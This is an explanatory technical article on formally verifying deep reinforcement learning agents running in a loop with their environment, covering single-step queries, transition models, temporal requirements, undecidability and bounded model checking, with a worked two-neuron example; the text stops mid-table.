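# Verifying deep reinforcement learning agents in a loop with their environment

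## Why a sequence of decisions is harder to verify than one

Deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network to make a sequence of decisions. The trained network, called an agent or a policy, receives a description of its surroundings and outputs an action. The action changes the surroundings, and the network receives a new description. Researchers have trained such agents to steer robots, set the rate at which a computer sends data over the internet, choose the quality of a video stream and schedule jobs in a computing cluster.

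Formal verification means trying to prove mathematically that a system meets a requirement in every case, or to find a case where it does not. Testing can reveal failures, but only in the cases that someone runs. Research on verifying neural networks has focused on networks used for one separate prediction at a time, such as image classifiers. An agent runs the same sort of network in a loop with its environment, and the loop can fail even when a proof about a single decision is correct.

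### The query for a single invocation

A feed-forward network computes its output in one pass through a series of layers. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of values from earlier layers, adds a constant, and usually applies a nonlinear function to the result. A very common choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. An invocation is one evaluation of the network on one input.

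*Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems* (Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues, 2021) describes a verification query about one invocation as a network N, a precondition P that constrains the inputs, and a postcondition Q that constrains the outputs. Q usually describes unwanted behaviour. The verifier searches for an input x for which P(x) and Q(N(x)) both hold. If one exists, the verifier returns SAT (satisfiable) and that input, which is a counterexample to the requirement. If none exists, it returns UNSAT (unsatisfiable), and the requirement holds for every input that satisfies P, even when there are infinitely many.

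Amir, Corsi and colleagues (2022), in *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems*, wrote such queries for a small wheeled robot, the Turtlebot. Its network has nine inputs (seven laser distance readings, plus the angle and distance to the target), two hidden layers of 16 ReLU neurons, and three outputs (move forward, turn left and turn right). In one query, P describes readings with an obstacle straight ahead and a free direction elsewhere, and Q is the statement that the network selects "forward". UNSAT means that the robot never drives into an obstacle straight ahead of it when it could have turned.

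A SAT answer is easier to check than an UNSAT answer. Anyone can run the network on the input that comes with a SAT answer and see the violation, whereas an UNSAT answer relies on the verifier having no bugs. Under the rules of VNN-COMP, an annual competition for neural network verifiers, when two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must produce a valid counterexample. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists requiring verifiers to produce proofs for their UNSAT answers as a longer-term goal.

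### The reinforcement learning loop

In reinforcement learning, time advances in discrete steps. At step t the agent observes a state s_t and outputs an action a_t, and the environment moves to a new state s_{t+1}, which is the agent's next input. During training the environment also returns a number, the reward r_t. The training algorithm adjusts the network's weights to raise the expected total E[Σ γ^t·r_t], where the discount factor γ (0 ≤ γ < 1) makes later rewards count for less. The usual model is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and a probability for each possible next state given the current state and action.

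After training, the network's weights stay fixed and the reward is no longer used. The network is then a function from observations to actions. The reactive environment is everything outside the network that responds to its action and so determines its next input. Together, the network and the environment form the closed loop.

Because training maximises an average, an agent can score well despite failures that are rare in the training environment. Amir, Corsi and colleagues trained Turtlebot agents with three standard algorithms and kept only those that succeeded in at least 96% of attempts during training. The scores of the remaining 780 agents gave no reason to prefer one over another, but verification showed that some could collide and some could circle forever without reaching the target.

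### One controller in two environments

A controller with two neurons is enough to show what the loop changes. Let the state be a single number x, the distance from some centre with a plus or minus sign for the side, and let the controller be

N(x) = ReLU(−x) − ReLU(x).

When x is positive, ReLU(−x) is 0 and ReLU(x) is x, so the output is −x. When x is negative, ReLU(−x) is −x and ReLU(x) is 0, so the output is again −x. This output is a push towards the centre that grows with the distance from it.

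"Always push towards the centre" is a property of one invocation, and two queries are enough to verify it. The first has the precondition x > 0 and the postcondition N(x) ≥ 0, meaning the push is absent or points outwards. The second is its mirror image, with x < 0 and N(x) ≤ 0. Both are UNSAT because N(x) = −x, which has the opposite sign to x whenever x is nonzero. At x = 0 the output is 0, and no correction is needed. The property therefore holds on the whole number line, so the preconditions are not too narrow.

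Now place the controller in the environment

x′ = x + c·N(x),

where x′ is the next state and the constant c measures how strongly an action moves the system. The requirement is that x should stay between −5 and 5. Substituting −x for N(x) gives x′ = (1 − c)·x. The two runs below start from x = 1.

| Step | State with c = 0.5 | State with c = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 2.25 |
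| 3 | 0.125 | −3.375 |
| 4 | 0.0625 | 5.0625 |

With c = 0.5, the state halves at every step. With c = 2.5, each push overshoots the centre and lands 1.5 times as far out on the other side, and the state leaves the safe range at step 4. The network N and the property that the verifier proved about it are the same in both columns. Any true statement about N alone is true in both environments, so a verifier cannot distinguish the safe loop from the unsafe one using a query that leaves out c.

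This loop can be solved by hand. After t steps, the distance from the centre is |1 − c|^t times the starting distance, so if c is between 0 and 2, a run that starts anywhere in the safe range never leaves it. We have no such formula for a trained network with dozens or thousands of neurons.

### What feedback adds to the problem

The requirement |x| ≤ 5 applies to a whole run of the system. With c = 2.5, no single step stands out as the mistake, because every push is toward the centre and is the same multiple of the distance from it. Starting from x = 1, the state stays in range for the first three steps, so checking only those steps misses the fault. The failure takes longer to appear when the state starts closer to the centre, and from x = 0.01 the state first leaves the range at step 16.

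Real agents also fail in this way. Amir, Corsi and colleagues describe a simulated Turtlebot that alternates between a right turn and a left turn. Either turn might be sensible by itself, but the robot turns on the spot and the agent is deterministic, so the same readings recur and the robot repeats the two turns forever. When the researchers placed an obstacle 30° to the robot's left, the network's input changed and the robot reached the target. Eliyahu and colleagues require that an agent controlling a sender's data rate not keep the rate too low for too long while network conditions are excellent. A single low rate does not violate this requirement, and a postcondition on one output cannot express it.

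Some requirements depend on only a single decision. The Turtlebot has no map and can meet any arrangement of obstacles, but it can only hit something by moving forward. Checking one invocation over the relevant sensor readings is therefore enough to rule out a collision at the next step. In *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) call this step-wise verification and distinguish it from multi-step verification, which covers sequences of invocations linked by the environment. They judge the step-wise tools the most mature, and only three of the entries in their comparison of methods are multi-step.

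A multi-step check also needs a model of the environment, since c appears nowhere in the network. In the example, the model is one line of arithmetic, but it can be more complex, as it is for the data-rate agent. *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Amir, Schapira and Katz, 2021) explains that this agent, called Aurora, reads statistics about its recent choices of rate, such as the share of data packets lost and the time the packets took to arrive, and then raises, keeps or lowers the rate. If a higher rate exceeds the connection's capacity, packets are lost, and the losses appear in the next inputs. Other senders share the connection, so the same action in the same observed state can have different consequences. The model must describe every consequence that matters, and the verifier's result holds only for environments that fit the model.

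That dependence is a problem in practice because engineers often train an agent in one environment and use it in another. Eliyahu and colleagues point out that Aurora's designers trained it on synthetic network conditions in an emulator and expected it to work on real networks. Even an agent trained on the live network can meet new conditions when routes change or new traffic appears. In the example, an agent can earn excellent rewards at c = 0.5 and then be deployed at c = 2.5.

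Feedback also changes which inputs matter. In a single-invocation query, the precondition P specifies them. In a closed loop, they depend on the starting states and the dynamics, which include the agent's own actions. Suppose every run starts with x between −1 and 1. With c = 0.5, the state never leaves that interval, so the network's output at x = 3 doesn't matter. If that output were wrong, a query whose P included x = 3 would return SAT with a genuine counterexample, but no run of the system would ever reach it. With c = 2.5, the same starting interval widens by half at each step until it extends beyond the safe range on both sides. P therefore produces false alarms if it is too wide and misses failures if it is too narrow. Choosing the right P requires working out which states the loop can reach, which is most of the original problem. Amir, Corsi and colleagues list the choice of P and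 Q among the things that repeated invocation makes significantly harder.

Then there is the build-up of small errors. Much work on single invocations concerns local robustness, the property that a small change in the input cannot cause a large change in the output. Marzari and colleagues note that an agent can be locally robust at every time step and still violate safety, because errors compound over a long run. The example makes this exact. Let a sensor misreport the state by some amount e, never larger than 0.01, so that the controller receives x + e. Its output changes by exactly the size of e, which is about as robust as a useful controller can be. The next state is now

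x′ = (1 − c)·x − c·e.

If the system starts at x = 0, a perfect sensor would keep it at rest forever. With c = 0.5, the effect of each past sensor error halves at every step while a new error is added, and the sum never exceeds 0.01. With c = 2.5, the effect of each error grows by half at every step, and in the worst case the state passes 5 at step 12. With c = 2, the effect stays the same size, so the state can drift by 0.02 per step and leave the range at step 251, long after most simulations would have stopped.

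Finally, the loop multiplies the size of the query. A ReLU neuron is either active, passing its input through, or inactive, with output zero. Once the status of every neuron is fixed, the network becomes a linear function, and standard methods solve linear problems quickly. But n neurons allow 2^n combinations of statuses, called activation patterns, and in the worst case a verifier has to check them all. Eliyahu and colleagues explain that to reason about t invocations in a row, the verifier must encode t copies of the network. A network with n neurons becomes a problem with t·n neurons, and the worst-case number of patterns rises from 2^n to 2^(t·n).

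The two neurons in the example allow 4 activation patterns in one invocation and up to 4^4 = 256 in four. The Turtlebot's 32 hidden neurons allow up to about 4.3 billion in one invocation and about 10^96 in ten. Verifiers are usable because most of these patterns cannot occur. In the example, a nonzero x activates exactly one of the two neurons, and the sign of the starting state determines the sign of every later state, so a run with a nonzero start can follow only two of the 256 patterns. A good verifier discards many impossible patterns at once. But the copies of the network are connected through the environment model, and the less precisely that model determines the next state, the fewer patterns the verifier can discard.

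### From a costly problem to an undecidable one

Verifying a fixed number of steps, t, is the same kind of problem as verifying one decision, although it grows from 2^n to 2^(t·n). Verifying a requirement about runs of unlimited length is a different kind of problem.

Verifying a single invocation of a ReLU network is an NP-complete problem, according to Eliyahu and colleagues, who cite a 2017 proof by Guy Katz and colleagues. NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in the class, and a fast method for solving any one of them would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Nobody has found such a method, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

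Checking a solution is the easy half of the result. Given an activation pattern, the network and the query turn into a set of linear inequalities, and linear programming decides quickly whether they have a solution. (P and Q have to be linear conditions too, as they are in most queries.)

To prove NP-hardness, it is enough to show that a verifier could solve a problem already known to be NP-complete. A VNN-COMP benchmark does this with 3-SAT, the task of finding true-or-false values for a list of variables so that every clause in a list is true. Each clause joins three variables or their negations with "or". Ladner and colleagues describe how Edoardo Manino, who proposed the benchmark, encodes a formula with v variables and m clauses as a network with one hidden layer of m + 2v ReLU neurons and two outputs. The formula has a solution exactly when some input gives a first output of at least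 1 and a second output of at most 0.

A network with those counts is easy to build. Each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1. The clause "a or b or not d" becomes the neuron ReLU(1 − a − b − (1 − d)), which is 0 if the clause is true and 1 if it is false, and the first output is 1 minus the sum of all such neurons. The second output is used to exclude values such as one half. It adds up a pair of neurons for each variable x, ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1), which is zero at 0 and at 1 and positive in between. A verifier that was fast on every ReLU network would therefore be fast on 3-SAT.

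Verifying a fixed number of steps keeps this classification if the environment is piecewise linear, as the network is, because t copies of the network and the links between them form one larger query of the same type. Without a limit on the number of steps, whether a run ever reaches a bad state is undecidable in general for loops built from ReLU networks, meaning that no algorithm can answer the question correctly for every loop.

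The reason is that such a loop can carry out any computation. A Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer, has a tape of symbols and a head that reads and writes at one position. Cut the tape at the head and it becomes two stacks, of which the machine touches only the tops. A whole stack of binary symbols b₁, b₂, b₃ and so on fits into one number,

s = (2b₁ + 1)/4 + (2b₂ + 1)/16 + (2b₃ + 1)/64 + …

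ReLU(4s − 2) − ReLU(4s − 3) recovers the top symbol b₁. Removing that symbol turns s into 4s − (2b₁ + 1), and adding a symbol b turns s into s/4 + (2b + 1)/4. The machine must also select which operation to apply based on its internal state. If f is a flag equal to 0 or 1 and z lies between 0 and 1, then ReLU(z + f − 1) equals z when f = 1 and 0 when f = 0.

A feed-forward ReLU network can perform all of these operations, so some network F maps each configuration of the machine to the next. Let the agent compute N(x) = F(x) − x in the environment x′ = x + N(x), which is the environment of the running example with c = 1 and several state variables. The closed loop then runs the machine one step per invocation. If "bad" means that the machine has halted, a general procedure for deciding closed-loop safety would also decide whether any given program halts, which Alan Turing proved impossible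 in 1936. Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag used this kind of encoding in the 1990s to show that networks that feed their output back into their input can simulate any Turing machine. Pascal Koiran, Michel Cosnard and Max Garzon proved in 1994 that two state variables are enough for piecewise-affine maps to do the same.

The encoding needs numbers of unlimited precision, which no computer has. With 32-bit numbers the loop has finitely many states, so an exhaustive search would end in principle. But the Turtlebot's observation has nine inputs, which at 32 bits each have 2^288 possible combinations, too many to search in practice.

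A particular loop can still be proved safe even though the general problem is undecidable. In the running example, the formula |1 − c|^t proves safety for every c between 0 and 2. But any method for runs of unlimited length must handle only a restricted class of loops, or sometimes fail to finish, or sometimes end without an answer.

### What single-invocation verifiers handle now

The limit of tens of thousands of neurons that Eliyahu and colleagues gave for verifiers in 2021 is out of date. The main track of VNN-COMP 2026 had 3,373 instances, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, decided 3,164 of them (about 94%), proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. It computes linear upper and lower bounds on the values in each layer and splits the problem into smaller cases until the bounds settle every one. Vibecheck,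 which its developers wrote in two months with an AI coding tool, came second with 3,108.

An overall percentage hides large differences between networks. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), gives results for each benchmark separately. One of the oldest benchmarks, ACAS Xu, consists of 45 networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid collisions. Each has 300 neurons and about 13,000 parameters (the weights and constants set during training). When researchers first verified these networks, some queries took days and others never finished. In 2025, three tools decided all 186 queries, with a limit of about two minutes per query.

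On image classifiers with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, α,β-CROWN decided 129 of 200 queries, finding counterexamples for 29. NNV reported 190 of the same 200 as proven, so the two tools contradicted each other on at least 19. NNV's developers describe one of their methods as giving only probabilistic guarantees, so what "verified" means in such results depends on the method used.

The largest network in the 2026 competition has 138 million parameters, but its inclusion does not show that any tool decided the queries about it. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN, with 1,000 seconds per query, still ran out of time on 2,994 of 60,000 queries about six newer image classifiers trained specifically to make proofs about them possible.

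Many agents are tiny by comparison. Eliyahu and colleagues observed that agents for computer systems tend to be small, presumably because human experts have already condensed the inputs into a few meaningful quantities. The Turtlebot agent has 32 hidden neurons, about a tenth as many as an ACAS Xu network. Verifiers can easily handle a single invocation of an agent that size, and the difficulty comes from the number of steps. Most image queries also cover only a small neighbourhood of one picture, while a proof about a closed loop has to cover every state the agent may be in.

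VNN-LIB, the competition's standard query language, could not express properties over several applications of the same network until version 2.0 was released in 2026. Every benchmark in the main track now comes in the new format, but the person who writes the query still has to specify how the environment connects one application to the next.

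## Writing the environment and the requirement as a checkable problem

Some requirements, such as the Turtlebot's rule against driving at an obstacle straight ahead, can be checked without a model of the environment. If a verifier proves that no possible input makes the network break such a rule, then no run of the closed loop can break it in any environment, because each run only feeds the network a sequence of those inputs.

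Amir and colleagues used only queries about single invocations to prove a property that holds in every run of DeepRM. This agent either assigns a cluster's processors and memory to one of five queued jobs or waits. They let the inputs that describe resource use take any value from empty to full, and proved that when all five jobs are identical, the network always ranks "schedule job 2" above "wait". This is a flaw because the agent tries to start a job even when the cluster is full.

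The verification problem has to include the environment when the rule fails on some inputs, because a run may or may not reach those inputs. It also has to include the environment when the requirement concerns an outcome, such as arriving at a target.

### Step-wise and multi-step tools

In their survey, Marzari and colleagues sort verification methods by whether their guarantees are formal or probabilistic, whether they are step-wise or multi-step, and how strong the guarantee is. A sound method never reports a proof of a false property, and a complete method always reaches an answer given enough time. Of the 17 entries in their table, 14 are step-wise, and two of the three multi-step entries give only probabilistic guarantees. The table omits a 2021 multi-step method by Michael Everett and colleagues that the survey's text presents as representative, so it somewhat understates the multi-step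 work. Even so, there are far fewer tools for multi-step checks, and Marzari and colleagues found no standard benchmarks for comparing them.

Some step-wise methods return the whole set of inputs on which the network fails. A multi-step check can use this set as its bad set and determine whether the loop ever enters it. Computing the set exactly is slow. For an aircraft collision-avoidance network, the survey reports that an exact method took 6,352 seconds, while an approximate one, PREMAP, took 12.8 seconds and found 90.8% of the set. A partial set is useful for debugging, but a safety proof needs a set that contains every failing input, because the loop might enter the missing 9.2%.

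The survey gives two conflicting definitions of a violation. Under the first, which is the usual query, a violation exists if some input in a set X produces an output in the unsafe set Y. The second is for methods that compute R(X), a set containing every output the network can produce from X. Under this definition, a violation exists only if R(X) lies entirely inside Y, which means that all the outputs are unsafe.

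The controller N(x) = −x from the running example shows the difference. Inputs from −3 to 1 give outputs from −1 to 3. If a push of 2 or more is unsafe, the input −2.5 is a violation under the first definition, but the second finds none because most of the outputs are safe. The usual condition for a proof is that R(X) and Y do not meet:

R(X) ∩ Y = ∅.

If the two sets overlap only partly, the result is inconclusive, and the method must split X into smaller pieces or search for a concrete violating input.

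Containment would be the right test for safety if Y listed the permitted outputs. Y does list them in the survey's robot example, where it requires a turn to score higher than "forward". Before relying on a verdict, it is worth checking whether Y contains the permitted outputs or the forbidden ones.

### States, initial states and transitions

A multi-step check describes the closed loop as a transition system (S, I, T). S is the set of states, and I is the set of states in which a run can begin. The relation T(x, x′) is true if state x′ can follow state x in one step. A run is a sequence of states x₁, x₂, x₃, … where x₁ is in I and T holds between each state and the next.

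Eliyahu and colleagues built a tool called whiRL on this scheme. Their states are the possible inputs of the network, so S is usually a box with a lower and an upper bound for each input. The agent is part of T. If g describes how the environment reacts and e stands for everything about that reaction that the state leaves open, then T(x, x′) is true when

x′ = g(x, N(x), e) for some possible e.

The network is deterministic, so x fixes N(x). T is usually nondeterministic, meaning that several states can follow x, because x contains only what the agent observes, and Aurora, for example, does not observe the other senders. The running example becomes nondeterministic once its sensor has an error of up to 0.01. With a perfect sensor, the only successor of x is (1 − c)·x. With the error, T(x, x′) holds whenever

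|x′ − (1 − c)·x| ≤ 0.01·c,

which gives a whole interval of successors. T attaches no probabilities to them. A proof covers all of them, including the case where the worst one occurs at every step.

Engineers can rarely write T exactly. They may know the physics only roughly or have to learn a model from data. The direction of the error determines which of the verifier's answers they can still trust.

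| T compared with the real transitions | UNSAT | SAT |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | The requirement holds | The violation is real |
| Too wide | The requirement holds | The violation may be spurious |
| Too narrow | The check may have missed a violation | The violation is real |

Suppose the real c in the running example can be anything from 0.5 to 1.5. If T allows values up to 2.5, the verifier reports a run that leaves the safe range, but the real system can never produce it. Now suppose the real c can be anything from 1.5 to 2.5, but an engineer measures it once and writes T with c = 1.5. In the model, the distance from the centre halves at every step and the verifier returns UNSAT, while the real system can still leave the range.

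When Eliyahu and colleagues cannot make T exact, they make it too wide, which keeps proofs valid but can cause false alarms. If T is too wide in one place and too narrow in another, neither proofs nor counterexamples are guaranteed to be valid. If its constraints contradict each other, the model has no runs, so every query returns UNSAT. One can check for this by running the query without the requirement, which should return SAT.

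The verifier also limits what T can contain. Eliyahu and colleagues recommend linear and piecewise-linear constraints, joined by "and", "or" and "not", because almost all the verifiers available to them accepted only such constraints.

### Aurora as a transition system

Aurora, the agent that controls a sender's data rate, receives three statistics for each of its last ten decisions.

| Statistic | Meaning | Possible values |
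|---|---|---|
| Latency gradient, g | How fast the packets' delay is rising or falling | Any number |
| Latency ratio, l | Average delay divided by the lowest delay so far | At least 1 |
| Sending ratio, s | Rate at which packets leave the sender divided by the rate at which they arrive | At least 1 |

Conditions are excellent when g is near 0 and both ratios are near 1. A sending ratio of 2 means packets leave twice as fast as they arrive.

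The verified network takes 30 inputs, three statistics for each of ten steps. It has one hidden layer of 48 ReLU neurons and a single output, for a total of 1,537 weights and constants. A positive output raises the sending rate, a negative output lowers it, and zero keeps it the same. Aurora's designers used the hyperbolic tangent, a smooth activation function that whiRL's underlying verifier could not handle, so Eliyahu and colleagues replaced it with ReLU and retrained the network until it earned similar rewards. Their verdicts therefore apply to the retrained network, and the original might get different verdicts despite the similar rewards.

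Write the state as x = (v₁, …, v₁₀), where vⱼ = (gⱼ, lⱼ, sⱼ) and v₁₀ is the newest entry. After one step, the oldest entry drops out, the others move up by one place, and a new entry joins at the end:

v′ⱼ = vⱼ₊₁ for j = 1, …, 9.

This sliding window carries 27 of the 30 inputs over to the next state, so only the three numbers in v′₁₀ are new.

On a real network, the agent's action affects all three new numbers, but the size of the effect depends on the capacity and the other traffic, which are not among the inputs. Eliyahu and colleagues write that the neural network's output determines the sending rate in the newest entry, but the inputs they list contain no sending rate. A model built from these 30 inputs alone has to allow all three new numbers to take any values within their bounds. The resulting T is too wide because it includes, for example, a connection with no other traffic on which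 losses get worse each time the sender slows down.

A tighter model would have to keep track of the rate. Zangooei, Weil and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking*, give Aurora's rule for changing it. If the action is a, the rate r becomes r·(1 + α·a) when a is zero or positive, and r/(1 − α·a) when a is negative, where α is a constant. On a link of capacity C with no other traffic and almost no buffer, the new sending ratio would then be

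s′₁₀ = max(1, r′/C).

If C is 100, r is 95 and the action raises the rate by 10%, the new rate is 104.5 and the sending ratio is 1.045. The action now affects the next state, but the state must also include r and C, and the rule multiplies r by the network's output. That product is not piecewise linear, so a verifier limited to piecewise linear constraints cannot handle it directly, which is a problem the wide model avoids.

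The window also keeps the query small. Ten separate network inputs would contain 300 numbers, but ten consecutive states of Aurora overlap, so they contain only 30 + 9·3 = 57 distinct ones. The window also limits how the system can repeat itself. If a state is its own successor, all ten of its entries must be equal, so three numbers describe the whole state.

In other agents, the action does appear directly in the next input. Pensieve chooses the quality at which a viewer's device downloads the next piece of a video, which is a few seconds long. One of its 25 inputs is the quality it chose last time, so T sets that input equal to the network's previous output. Another input is the number of pieces remaining, which T lowers by one at each step. Pensieve also receives past download times and download speeds, which depend on each other through the size of each piece. Eliyahu and colleagues could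 not express that relationship in general, so they fixed one of the two in their queries.

The set of initial states, I, also differs. For Aurora, I contains every state, because network conditions can change at any moment and the agent should cope from any state. For Pensieve, I contains only states in which the device has downloaded one piece at the default quality and the rest of the history is zero.

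### Requirements as formulas

A requirement on runs needs a set of bad states B or a set of good states G. Either set can be defined in terms of the network's output, since the state x determines N(x). The verifier searches for a violation, as it does in a query about one invocation, but here the violation is a run.

**Safety** means that no run reaches a bad state. A violation is a finite run that ends in one:

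I(x₁) ∧ T(x₁, x₂) ∧ … ∧ T(xₙ₋₁, xₙ) ∧ B(xₙ).

For Aurora, one safety requirement is that the agent must lower its rate when many packets are getting lost but the delay is still short. This combination occurs on links with small buffers, which drop packets instead of queueing them. The bad states are

B(x): −0.01 ≤ gⱼ ≤ 0.01, 1 ≤ lⱼ ≤ 1.01 and sⱼ ≥ 2 for every j, and N(x) ≥ 0.

Every state of Aurora is an initial state, so any bad state is a complete violating run of length one. The transition relation T therefore doesn't affect the result, and the requirement is a step-wise query written in multi-step notation. A claim to have verified a safety property of a closed loop may mean only this, which readers can check by looking at the set of initial states I.

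**Liveness** means that something good keeps happening, or more exactly that every infinite run contains infinitely many good states. A violation is an infinite run that from some step m onwards contains none:

I(x₁) ∧ T(xᵢ, xᵢ₊₁) for all i ≥ 1 ∧ ¬G(xᵢ) for all i ≥ m.

Aurora should eventually raise its rate if conditions stay excellent. The states that are not good are

¬G(x): −0.01 ≤ gⱼ ≤ 0.01, 1 ≤ lⱼ ≤ 1.01 and sⱼ = 1 for every j, and N(x) ≤ 0.

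Any state with worse conditions counts as good, so the requirement doesn't restrict the agent there. The agent violates the requirement only if conditions stay excellent forever and, from some point on, it never raises the rate.

No verifier can write out an infinite run, so whiRL looks for a finite run that contains no good state and returns to a state it has already visited. The system could repeat that loop forever. Eliyahu and colleagues point out that this search misses infinite runs that never repeat a state. In the running example with c = 0.5, a run starting from 1 halves the state at every step, so it never repeats a state and never reaches 0. If 0 were the only good state, this run would violate liveness, but a search for loops would not find it.

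**Bounded liveness** sets a deadline. Pensieve needs one because its count of remaining pieces falls at every step, so it can never return to an earlier state. A violation is a run of k states with no good state from step l to step k:

I(x₁) ∧ T(x₁, x₂) ∧ … ∧ T(xₖ₋₁, xₖ) ∧ ¬G(xₗ) ∧ … ∧ ¬G(xₖ).

Pensieve downloads video in four-second pieces. Under one of its requirements, a state is not good if the device has at least four seconds of video buffered, each past download took less than four seconds, and the neural network still picks the lowest quality. One poor choice is harmless, but a viewer with a fast connection should not have to watch the whole video at the lowest quality. Amir and colleagues classify the same requirement as safety because every download ends. The difference is only in name, since a finite run is enough to show a violation.

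**Reach-avoid** requirements combine a target set R with a forbidden set A. Every run must reach the target within K steps and stay out of the forbidden set until then:

for every run x₀, x₁, … there is a t ≤ K with x_t ∈ R and xᵢ ∉ A for all i ≤ t.

The Turtlebot's task has this form, with the target position as R and collisions as A. The task needs both parts because a robot could avoid every obstacle by never moving, or might reach the target quickly by driving through obstacles. In the running example with c = 0.5, suppose runs start anywhere between −4 and 4, R is the set of states within 0.1 of the centre, and A is the set of states more than 5 from the centre. After t steps, the distance from the centre is at most 4/2^t, which is 0.125 for t = 5 and 0.0625 for t = 6. The requirement therefore holds for K = 6 and fails for K = 5.

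Linear temporal logic, a standard notation for such requirements, uses □ for "always", ◇ for "eventually" and U for "until". Safety becomes □¬B, liveness becomes □◇G, and reach-avoid without a deadline becomes (¬A) U R. Marzari and colleagues describe how a verifier can translate such a formula into an automaton (a small machine that tracks progress towards satisfying the formula) and check the automaton and the environment model together. They warn that the combined model can be exponentially larger than the original.

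### Point properties and symbolic properties

All these formulas depend on the input ranges someone writes into them. Zangooei and colleagues argue that whiRL and similar tools can check only "point properties", where the observed state and the action it is compared with are both constants, with at most small perturbations around the state. A proof about one point covers little of what an agent may encounter, and an expert has to decide which points are worth checking.

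The ranges in whiRL's queries for Aurora do not fit that description well. In the query about excellent conditions, ten latency gradients and ten latency ratios vary independently, and only the ten sending ratios are fixed. The intervals are only 0.02 and 0.01 wide, so one could still call this a point with small perturbations. But in the query about heavy losses, each of the ten sending ratios can be any number from 2 up. Each query also covers every output on one side of zero rather than a specific action.

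The criticism fits Pensieve better. Amir and colleagues checked download times from 4 to 15 seconds in steps of 0.1, with the same time for all eight past downloads in each query. That gives 111 values and leaves out any history in which a slow download follows a faster one. Their query for DeepRM, however, covered every level of resource use, and Zangooei and colleagues do not cite that work.

Width aside, the ranges are arbitrary. Eliyahu and colleagues call their choice of constants "fairly ad hoc". Nothing about the internet makes a latency ratio of 1.01 excellent but not a ratio of 1.02, and a proof for 1.01 does not extend to 1.02.

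The alternative that Zangooei and colleagues propose, a symbolic property, does not require anyone to specify the right action for a given state. It compares the agent's actions on two related inputs. If π(x) is the action that the agent selects in state x, s is a small change to the state, and f measures the difference between two actions, the requirement is

f(π(x), π(x + s)) ≤ d for every x in X and every permitted s.

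For robustness, each component of s lies between −ε and ε, and f is the absolute difference, so a small change in the input can change the action by at most d. For monotonicity, only one input changes, and only in one direction. If Pensieve measures a higher download speed and everything else stays the same, it should not choose a much lower quality:

π(x) − π(x + s) ≤ d.

(The paper's general formula for an increasing relationship has this difference the other way round, which would limit rises instead of drops. Its formula for Aurora has the right order.)

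The diffRL tool places two copies of the network side by side and links their inputs through s. Agents such as Pensieve select the action with the highest score, and verifiers handle that choice poorly when the selected action is not fixed in advance. The tool therefore writes a separate query for each pair of actions that would break the property. Pensieve has six quality levels, and there are six ways to drop by three or more levels, so checking monotonicity takes six queries. The property holds if all six are UNSAT.

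This method finds failures that few experts would think to look for. CMARS, an agent that shares out radio capacity in a mobile network, can allocate up to 30 units. Zangooei and colleagues found a lightly loaded state in which changing the inputs by at most 0.001 moved its allocation from 3 units to 29. They did not need to know the correct allocation, because no sensible rule would produce such different allocations from nearly identical inputs.

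Symbolic properties still need an input range X, whose size can be misleading. For a version of Aurora with nine inputs, diffRL proved three properties on 70% of each input's range and found violations of all three on the full range. That 70% per input covers only 0.7⁹, or about 4%, of the possible input combinations. Zangooei and colleagues define partial coverage by cutting equal amounts from both ends of each range. Minimal delay and zero loss are at the ends of their ranges, so partial coverage probably excludes the excellent conditions that whiRL's queries describe.

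diffRL uses two copies of the network to compare responses at the same moment, one to the actual reading and one to a slightly different reading. It does not check two invocations in a row, because no T connects an action to the next input. Zangooei and colleagues argue that the result still covers every trajectory, because it holds for every input in X however the system got there. That is correct for rules about single decisions, as long as the system stays inside X.

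Checking robustness and monotonicity does not verify outcomes. An Aurora agent that always outputs zero is robust and never reacts in the wrong direction, but it violates the liveness requirement because it never raises its rate. Zangooei and colleagues acknowledge that a constant policy passes their checks, and they recommend the checks for agents that already earn good rewards. Even with good training rewards, passing the checks does not guarantee that the requirement holds, since the controller in the running example is robust and monotone and still fails at c = 2.5.

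## Searching for violations by unrolling the loop

A closed loop can have infinitely many states and can run forever, so a program cannot check every run in turn. Bounded model checking makes the search finite by limiting the number of steps. The user chooses a depth k, and a verifier looks for a run of at most k steps that starts in an initial state and reaches a bad one. With the states numbered x₀, x₁, …, xₖ, the formula is

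I(x₀) ∧ T(x₀, x₁) ∧ … ∧ T(xₖ₋₁, xₖ) ∧ (B(x₀) ∨ B(x₁) ∨ … ∨ B(xₖ)).

As before, I describes the initial states, T the possible transitions, and B the bad states. Each state can still take infinitely many values, so a single query covers infinitely many runs.

### Copying the network once per step

A neural network verifier expects one network, one precondition and one postcondition. To put the formula into that form, a tool unrolls the loop:

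1. Place k copies of the network side by side and treat them as one large network. The copies share the same weights, but each has its own inputs and outputs.
2. Constrain the inputs of the first copy with I.
3. Link each copy to the next through T, so that the state and action at one step limit the state at the following step.
4. Ask the verifier for values that make at least one state bad.
5. If the answer is UNSAT, raise k by one and repeat until a violation appears or time runs out.

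If B refers to the action in the last state, the query needs one more copy to compute that action. The links in step 3 involve outputs as well as inputs, which an ordinary precondition does not. Eliyahu and colleagues note that many verifiers support this, including Marabou, which they use. Starting with a small k keeps the early queries quick to solve and means the first violation found is as short as possible.

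For the running example with c = 2.5, let the initial states be those with |x| ≤ 1 and the bad states those with |x| > 5. The query at depth k is then

−1 ≤ x₀ ≤ 1,

yₜ = ReLU(−xₜ) − ReLU(xₜ) and xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + 2.5·yₜ for t = 0, …, k − 1,

|xₜ| > 5 for some t from 0 to k.

Each step multiplies the distance from the centre by 1.5, which gives these answers:

| Depth k | Greatest possible distance after k steps | Answer |
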